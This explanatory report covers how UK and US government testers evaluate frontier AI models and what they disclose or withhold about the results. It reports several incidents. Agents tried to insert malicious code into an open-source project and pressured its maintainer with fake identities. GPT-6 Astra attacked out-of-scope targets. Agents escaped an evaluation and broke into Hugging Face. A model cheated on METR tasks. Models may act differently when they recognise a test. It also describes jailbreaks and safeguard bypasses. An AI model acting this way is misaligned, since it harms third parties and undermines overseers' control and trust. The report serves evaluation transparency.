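# What governments disclose and withhold about their tests of AI models

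## Who tests AI models for governments, and what a full test report would contain

Several governments now test the most advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and whether it might act outside human control. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model to the public. Developers run similar tests and describe them in a system card, a report usually published at release. A government test adds a second opinion from people who do not profit from the model and who may know things about hackers and weapons programmes that the developer does not.

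A government may publish a long technical report on its test of an AI model, a single paragraph, or nothing at all. It may also publish one part of a test and withhold another, for instance by announcing a score without saying which version of the model it tested.

### The testing bodies

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI cannot compel anyone to submit a model and works through voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft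 and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

According to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and had no permanent director. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies whose models it examines (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

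That British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The one-eighth ratio puts its budget at roughly $80 million a year. It too depends on developers' consent. After its first year, UK AISI described its methods in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* and judged the science too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. In either country, a developer can therefore release a model whatever a government test shows.

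US national-security agencies now run a separate process. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that measures skill at cyberattack. The director of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence and covers only cyber ability, whereas CAISI also looks at chemical and biological weapons.

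Little is publicly known about how far this process has got. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency was talking to developers about access, which might mean using a company's hosted service or running the model inside a government system. He did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

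The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts it in charge of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, require access to a model to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not oblige the Office to publish what it finds, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

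### One test from start to finish

A pre-deployment test begins when the developer grants access. UK AISI asks for two versions of the model: the one the public will get, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards, such as filters and monitors, and to train the model further on particular tasks. NIST likewise reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses all of a tester's harmful requests, the tester learns how well the refusals work but not what an attacker could do after getting past them. Some developers also supply documents, such as those Anthropic gave CAISI on known weaknesses and on how its safety mechanisms work, which Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*.

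UK AISI restricts information about its tests even among its own staff. It gives each major company and each exercise a code name, and shares the details only with staff on a named list who need to know them.

The tester then chooses the scope. UK AISI prioritizes the most serious harms and areas where a government has expertise that others lack. For each, it tries to trace a path from something a model can do, such as writing a certain kind of code, to actual damage, such as an attack on a power grid. The choice of scope matters because UK AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one cyber domain to another, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the rest. Testers also write down their methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, since they may have very little time once it arrives.

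The tester then runs the model. UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three levels of effort. Automated tests come first. They take a few days to run, but one to two weeks from start to finish because the results also have to be checked and written up. If the tests turn up something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks trying harder to draw out what the model can do, and domain experts may then probe it for several more weeks. Human experts or software score the answers. The software is often a second language model that follows an expert's marking guide. Hacking tasks are easier to mark because the tester hides a short piece of text, the "flag", inside a target computer, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag.

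The results then go to the developer, ideally early enough for it to make changes before release. They also go to other officials. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who may take part in the evaluations. Publication comes last and may not happen. CBS News noted that under the June order, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say whether they took part in one.

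Information about a model passes through several parties before it reaches the public, and each can withhold it. The developer can decline to provide a version of the model or an explanation of it, the tester can leave a finding out of its report, and officials above the tester can block the report's publication.

### Six details that make a result readable

Suppose a government body tests Heron, an invented model, some weeks before its release and publishes a single sentence: "Heron took over a simulated company network in 30% of attempts." A reader would need six details to interpret that result.

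The scope is what the evaluation set out to test and what it left out. Heron's testers tested whether the model, working alone, could get from one infected office computer to the server that holds the payroll. They did not try it on industrial machinery or on writing fraudulent emails, or check how reliably the finished product refuses to help a criminal.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. The testers used the March 3 checkpoint, but the developer trained the model for three more weeks and released the March 24 version. Such gaps may be hard to avoid, and UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one. It concedes that nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be.

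Access and safeguards cover which version of the model the testers had, for how long, and with which protections. Heron's testers had a helpful-only version without filters for ten working days and could not train it further. The 30% therefore measures Heron's underlying ability, and a customer using the model with all its safeguards might get much less out of it.

The method has three parts. The harness is the software, tools, instructions and limits within which the model runs. Heron had a command line and common scanning tools, no internet connection, and a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Elicitation is the testers' work to get the model's best performance. They spent two days improving Heron's instructions on separate practice networks. Scoring is how they turned behaviour into a number. An attempt counted only if Heron brought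 back the flag from the payroll server, so a run that completed eleven of the twelve steps scored zero.

A full report would give the result with its uncertainty. Heron succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The developer's previous model succeeded in 2 of 20, or 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 30%. Heron's success rate was three times as high, but the intervals overlap, and 20 attempts each are too few to establish that Heron is better. A human baseline, such as how long a professional needed on the same network, would also help.

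The last item in a full report is what was done about the finding. Heron's developer added a monitor to catch this kind of attack. The testers got round it once in two days, the developer altered it, and nobody tested the altered version. The public sometimes gets a similar account of a real case, usually from the company. According to Rozen and Godoy, Anthropic said that CAISI's testers had got past its safeguards by substituting characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and that it had since patched these holes. This is useful, but it is the developer's own account of its repair.

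### Four audiences

A government can withhold a detail from the public and still share it with others. A test has at least four audiences, and they need different things from it.

The developer needs enough information to fix the problem, which in Heron's case means the full record of the six successful attacks. Other parts of government need to know what to defend against. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes day-to-day sharing of findings with companies, national-security partners and foreign counterparts, while the public gets an overview of trends. Legislators and auditors have to judge whether the testing body is competent and whether anyone acts on its warnings. They may need confidential records to do this, but seldom a working attack. The public, including researchers, journalists and businesses that will use the model, has only what others choose to publish.

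Even developers do not see every detail of the tests run on their models. UK AISI wants them to trust its results without learning its full methods, and it asks them to guarantee that they will not log its test questions while the model is answering them.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on Congress's behalf. Congress could still ask for the test results, but nothing in the order ensures that it will be told they exist. A company that takes part will presumably learn how its own model scored, though its engineers without security clearances may not.

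### Secret questions and secret rules

Testers keep held-out tests, whose questions stay private, because a good test often depends on this secrecy. If the questions get out, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score will then measure memory as much as skill. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it unveiled in July 2026, will grade models on exclusive data. Such data are useful for as long as they stay exclusive. If the questions in a cyber test get out, they might also show an adversary which attacks a government knows how to detect.

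Governments can publish the rules for judging a model without revealing the test questions, just as students can know the syllabus and pass mark without seeing the exam paper in advance. These rules cover which models must meet the standard, which abilities count, what score is too high and what happens when a model reaches it.

In the US process, the benchmark and the threshold are both classified, though officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework that sets out how reviews work is unclassified, but the White House has withheld it too. An official said that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework in August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*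 reports that people in the industry worried the other companies would stay out of a voluntary scheme they knew so little about.

A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, offers a case for this secrecy. It argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government an early look at capabilities that matter for attack and defence, which any government would want to keep to itself. It also argues that there is probably not much of a method to hide yet. The first point is a good reason to protect findings, but it does little to justify hiding the rules. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, more sensibly proposes withholding whatever might help someone mount an attack and publishing the criteria and the definition of a covered model. For Heron, the layout of the simulated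 network would stay secret, but the success rate at which officials would ask the developer to delay release could be public. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether 30% was a cause for alarm.

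## What published government evaluations reveal and leave out

Published evaluations differ widely in how many of the six details they give. Six publications from May 2024 to August 2026 show most of the ways the British and American institutes have reported their tests. In two, UK AISI withheld the models' names. The other four name the models, though a name does not always identify the version tested.

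### Results without model names

UK AISI published the first British results in May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a blog post about five language models that the public could already use. It called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It had run the tests the month before, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

The models answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. Most models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and take up to an hour over each question. The most capable models solved more than half of 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students but struggled with 12 for university students. Two models completed 20–40% of the software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none completed a longer one. UK AISI also tried to get past the models' refusals with simple attacks, such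 as pasting a harmful question into a prepared prompt. Within five tries, every model it reported on complied with almost every harmful question.

UK AISI described its software tools, how it marked answers and the number of attempts, but gave no reason for hiding the models' names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders did not know whether the testers had the latest versions. The safeguard results were hard to use because the models were identified only by colour. Without any attack, Green complied with up to 28% of UK AISI's private harmful questions, while most of the others complied with far fewer. A company that had built a product on one of the five models could not find out whether that model was Green. Each developer did receive the detailed findings for its own model.

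UK AISI called the results it published a subset. It wrote that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to its attacks, but it showed attack results for only four of them, leaving out the model it called Yellow. It also wrote that another model, Green, had attempted the long software tasks, then wrote two sentences later that it had not.

In December 2025 UK AISI withheld names again, this time by pooling its results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 models, and many of its charts show the best score any model had reached by a given date. By 2025 the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. (UK AISI defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years' professional experience.) Success on software tasks that take a human at least an hour rose from under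 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

In the same publication, UK AISI reports finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another. The two models came out six months apart, but UK AISI does not identify them. It does name OpenAI and Anthropic where it describes new kinds of defence, so readers learn which companies have added protections but not how well each company's model resisted jailbreaks.

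UK AISI explains several of these omissions in an appendix. It did not label models or developers because it wanted to show trends rather than rank them. It withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It tested some models before release, or with safeguards different from the public ones, but it does not mark which results came from those models.

According to the appendix, the charts also place each model at its first release date, even where UK AISI tested a later checkpoint. If a developer improves a model for six months after release and UK AISI tests the improved version, the chart shows the better score at the original date, and the next model looks like a smaller step than it was. UK AISI acknowledges that it may therefore understate the pace of improvement in some places. This has little effect on a broad trend, but a reader cannot assume that any single point shows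 the score of the version on sale at that date.

### Results for named models

The most detailed of the six publications is the technical report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). US AISI is now called CAISI. The two institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it on December 5, 2024, and published their findings 13 days after the release.

CAISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of four older models, with a standard error of about eight percentage points on each figure. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. On UK AISI's set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private, o1 did slightly worse than the best older model. In biology, CAISI found o1 weaker than human experts in four of five sets of questions and about equal to them in the fifth, which tested reading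 tables in research papers. In machine-learning engineering, o1 scored 48% on a scale where 100% is the best human result, almost the same as the best older model.

The testers were open about much of what they had not done. UK AISI listed the areas of hacking it had skipped, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and attacks on critical infrastructure. Both institutes said that the early o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They said they had adjusted their harness to help it, and that a better-prepared version might score higher. UK AISI published an example prompt from its hacking challenges, and CAISI gave o1's success rate on each of its 40 challenges.

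They were much less precise about the model itself. For the older models they gave exact dated identifiers, so that anyone could run the same tests on the same versions. For o1 they wrote only that they had tested "a version" without the full set of safeguards planned for release. They did not say which safeguards were missing or how many days of access they had. OpenAI's system card doesn't give these details either. In it, OpenAI mentions that the two governments tested a version of o1 and adds that it has not included their evaluations.

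UK AISI withheld its biology findings entirely, writing that it was not publishing them "at this time", and gave no reason. It can't have had a blanket rule against publishing them, because it reported biology scores in May 2024 and again in December 2025. In both cases, however, readers could not match a score to a product. UK AISI may have been unwilling to publish biology results for a named model, although it has never said so.

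One of the published numbers is also in doubt. UK AISI's summary of the cyber results says o1 solved 46% of the apprentice-level challenges, the same as the best older model. The detailed results give 36% for o1 and 46% for the older model, as does the shorter web version, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. UK AISI used 13 apprentice-level challenges. Solving six would give 46%, but no whole number gives 36%, since four would be 31% and five 38%. UK AISI may have weighted the challenges in a way it did not describe, or it may have copied the figure from its results for finding vulnerabilities, a single skill on which o1 also scored 36%. A list of results for each challenge, like the one CAISI printed, would show which figure is right. CAISI made a smaller mistake. It described nine machine-learning tasks but gave results for eight, and its averages match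 those eight.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run themselves. CAISI ran it on rented servers in April 2026. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

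V4 Pro did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some public tests, such as a set of hard science questions, where it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap was much wider on the two held-out tests. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 79%. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI said it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look weak.

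To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI then placed the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

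CAISI published its token budgets, its settings and the type of chip it used, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro's hacking score of 32% is weaker than it looks, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the test and disclosed this only in a footnote. CAISI does not say how large the subset was or why it did not run the whole test.

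The larger gap is that CAISI reported nothing on whether V4 Pro refuses harmful requests or could help someone make a weapon. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) did cover some safety questions, namely security and censorship, in DeepSeek's earlier models. CAISI did not explain why it left these subjects out in 2026, or say whether it had tested them and withheld the results.

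### Two British reports on cyber tests

UK AISI published more about individual models in 2026. In April, it named both the model and its developer, Anthropic, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, UK AISI put the full details of the simulation in a separate paper. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that UK AISI later tested a newer version, also called Mythos, which passed a simulation of an industrial control system that the earlier version had not.

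UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) discloses an unplanned incident during a hacking exercise for AI agents (models that can use software tools and act over many steps). The agents had open access to the internet, with some safety filters switched off, and in late July some of them began to act against real people and organisations. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone had come to harm.

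UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) reports that seven models were tested and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Civil Service World names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved and adds that customers could not buy either model in the form UK AISI tested.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is an average over seven models. A reader would need to know how many of the runs used Mythos 5 to work out how often it misbehaved. UK AISI's two accounts also differ on what it ran. Its blog post, which Cyber Daily quotes, describes a single challenge run 122 times. Its longer technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post, describes 122 attempts on two challenges.

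UK AISI was unusually open about the test conditions and its own part in the incident. The 35-page technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These include the disabled safeguards and the fact that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. UK AISI both published the findings and had to fix the problem. It stopped the tests and, on October 1, published an update on the security changes it had made since and the work still to do.

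### The six details compared

The August report describes an incident, and the Mythos Preview report covers only hacking. The other four evaluations each cover several fields, so they are easier to compare. The table's ratings for method apply only to the results the institutes published.

| Detail | UK AISI, five models, May 2024 | CAISI and UK AISI, o1, December 2024 | UK AISI, trends, December 2025 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 |
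|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly stated: four areas, but only a subset of results | Stated | Partly stated: fields listed, but only some tests reported | Partly stated: benchmarks listed, safeguards and weapons not mentioned |
| Checkpoint | Absent | Partly stated: "a version" of o1 | Absent | Stated: a named model that anyone can download |
| Access and safeguards | Partly stated: public models through standard access | Partly stated: some safeguards missing, none listed | Partly stated: in general terms, not model by model | Partly stated: servers and settings given, safeguards not mentioned |
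| Method | Stated | Stated | Partly stated: high-risk methods withheld | Stated |
| Result and uncertainty | Partly stated: by colour name | Partly stated: UK biology withheld, one score in two versions | Partly stated: models not identified | Stated |
| What was done about it | Partly stated: findings sent to developers | Partly stated: findings sent to OpenAI | Partly stated: new defences described in general | Absent |

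The institutes describe their methods most thoroughly and say the least about what happened after testing. UK AISI and CAISI told developers what they had found, but they did not report in any of the four published evaluations that a developer had changed a particular model as a result, or that they had retested a model after a change.

Governments also explain small omissions more readily than large ones. CAISI said that a score was missing from the DeepSeek table because of a technical problem with one American model, and in the o1 report it said that it had skipped one set of repeated biology runs because of the cost. But governments gave no reason for leaving out the biology findings, the names of the May 2024 models, or a list of o1's safeguards. Secrecy may well have been justified in some of these cases, but readers can't tell whether UK AISI withheld its biology results because they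 were dangerous, because OpenAI objected, or because they weren't ready.

Naming the tested models has not become steadily more common. UK AISI identified models by colour names in May 2024, then named o1 that December. A year later it combined its results across models, and after that it named Mythos Preview. It was still naming models in September 2026, when it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models.

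### Foreign and unreleased models

CAISI's published reports only partly support the expectation that it would say more about a Chinese model that anyone can download than about an unreleased American one. The reason to expect this is that a developer such as OpenAI can withdraw its cooperation, whereas CAISI needs nothing from DeepSeek.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro identifies the model more exactly than the o1 report does, and it includes a full table of scores. The o1 report is longer, though, and in several ways more informative. It covers biology in more depth and compares o1 with and without biology software. It also gives results for each hacking challenge, standard errors for each model, and a long account of what the testers would do with more time. CAISI publishes named scores for American models too, and its DeepSeek report includes results for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus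 4.6 on the same tests, though only as points of comparison.

V4 Pro is a poor test of the idea because it is both foreign and freely available. The British reports suggest that availability matters less than one might think. UK AISI has published named results for closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which are foreign to the UK. Some of these results are for versions with safeguards switched off, which no customer could use.

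CAISI also tests unreleased models, but the o1 report came out after o1 did, and both DeepSeek reports concern models that were already public. Before an American model is released, therefore, CAISI usually publishes no details of its tests.

### How many evaluations CAISI has published

NIST announced on May 5, 2026, that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", but did not mention publishing them. Some secondary accounts misreport this as 40 published evaluations. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* (2026) reports it correctly.

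At least four CAISI evaluations were public by that date. Two were joint pre-deployment tests with UK AISI, the one on o1 and an earlier one, published in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other two were the DeepSeek evaluations of 2025 and 2026. Four out of more than 40 is just under a tenth. Even if the true number were eight, CAISI would have left about four out of five evaluations unpublished.

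The published share of those 40 may be even smaller. NIST gave the figure right after describing what its agreements with developers allow, so "such evaluations" probably means tests under those agreements. NIST has not named DeepSeek as a party to one, and CAISI could test V4 Pro without an agreement because the model was free to download. If the figure covers only tests under agreements, the two joint tests are the only published evaluations among the 40, or about one in 20.

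NIST didn't publish a list of the 40 evaluations, and CAISI stopped publishing evaluations later in 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know which models CAISI tested, or whether it counts three rounds of tests on one model as one evaluation or three.

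## How missing details change what a test result means

A published score can support opposite conclusions when a detail of the test is missing. Tests of a few models in 2026 show how much each detail matters. Private organisations ran some of these tests and published enough about their methods for outsiders to compare a model's scores under different conditions.

### Two checkpoints with one name

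In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. A reader who saw only the success rates, 30% and then 60%, would conclude that Mythos Preview had become twice as good in a month.

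Ten attempts can't establish that. A model that succeeds 45% of the time in the long run will sometimes finish three attempts in ten and sometimes six, just as a fair coin doesn't always land heads five times in ten. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which long-run success rates fit a small number of attempts:

limits = [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the limits are (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% and 60%. For 6 in 10, they are (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% and 83%. The earlier intervals for Heron, the invented model, come from the same formula.

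The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both checkpoints could have the same success rate. Overlap is only a rough check, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, one checkpoint would lead the other by three or more successes about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts each and the same percentages, the intervals would be 22–40% and 50–69%, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

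A reader therefore needs to know both the version tested and the number of attempts. Without the version, a reader would naturally treat the two results as 20 attempts by one model and get 45%, which may not be accurate for either checkpoint. A reader who knew there were two checkpoints, but not how many attempts each made, would take the doubling as established.

UK AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial simulation that the earlier one had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI also records how far each attempt gets, which gives more information than counting only complete attacks. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but had never finished, so counting only complete attacks would have given it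 the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

The shared name contributed to a public argument about how good Mythos Preview was. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint and half as many as the newer one. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 seemed just as capable. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, attributes part of the disagreement to the two versions. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the stronger version around seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The weaker version was very close to GPT-5.5, so the sceptics were right about that version.

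Even dates don't reliably distinguish the two versions. Epoch AI calls the stronger one "April" because Anthropic gave it to selected partners on April 7. But UK AISI's April results appear to come from the weaker one, which Epoch AI calls "early", so a reader who matched those results to the "April" version would probably be wrong.

### Results with safeguards switched off

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and published the results in September 2026. It placed the model in simulated security exercises that could not affect live systems. Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside the limits of the exercise in more than a quarter of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks much less often, and GPT-5.5 never did. UK AISI had switched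 off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity.

The result is good evidence that Astra itself can complete such an attack, and under these conditions it sometimes launched one that nobody had requested. This matters to anyone who runs the model without the classifiers or finds a way past them.

But the result can't show how often the released product would behave this way. OpenAI describes several layers of protection against cyber abuse: training the model to refuse, classifiers that monitor the system while it runs, and later analysis to detect and disrupt misuse. To estimate the risk from the product, a reader would need to know what share of attacks gets past those layers. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 30 of every 100 runs with its classifiers off. If the classifiers stop 99% of attempts, about 0.3 attacks per 100 runs get through, but if they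 stop only half, 15 do. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way whether the classifiers are on or off, and that it doesn't try again after a failure.

In December 2026, UK AISI published a test of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter protections, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That objection is fair if someone treats the test as a measurement of the product. But the reply, as reported, included no figure for how often the protections work, so customers can't tell from it how much risk remains.

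Switching off safeguards does not fully explain the September result either. OpenAI ran its own test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, whereas UK AISI found that Astra was worse than Sol at staying within bounds.

Both findings could be correct, because the tests used different scenarios. OpenAI based its test on a July incident in which its agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, while UK AISI simulated a different kind of attack. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and UK AISI's software automatically told it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have said no, so the automatic reply probably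 raised Astra's score for misbehaviour. The reply can't account for all the misbehaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, and Astra still completed occasional attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

UK AISI and, in Astra's system card, OpenAI also warn that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its results. A reader who saw only one of the two headlines would have a firm opinion on whether Astra respects limits, without knowing that a competent tester had found the opposite.

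### Two harnesses on the same day

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains the two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal set-up. From one move to the next, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

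The two headline figures also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. Astra scored 62.7% at "max" and 99.9% at "high", the latter in the Provider Adapter harness. At "max" in that harness, it scored 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% there. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

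According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares different companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. Officials who want to know what an attacker could achieve with a model should care more about the adapter score, since an attacker will use whatever works best. To rank an American model against a Chinese one, they need a common harness, or at least one that works equally well for both.

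The widely shared figures were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the difference. Under the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

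Sol's low score was partly due to the harness. In July, OpenAI had found that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled Sol's results (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In the mismatched comparison, only Astra had these two features, but the whole gain was credited to the newer model.

### Three scores from the same runs

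Testers can also get very different results from a single set of runs, depending on what they count as success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

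| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model will do a job as instructed. But it may understate ability, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model never did, though some shortcuts show real skill at finding weaknesses in software. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is effectively no limit.

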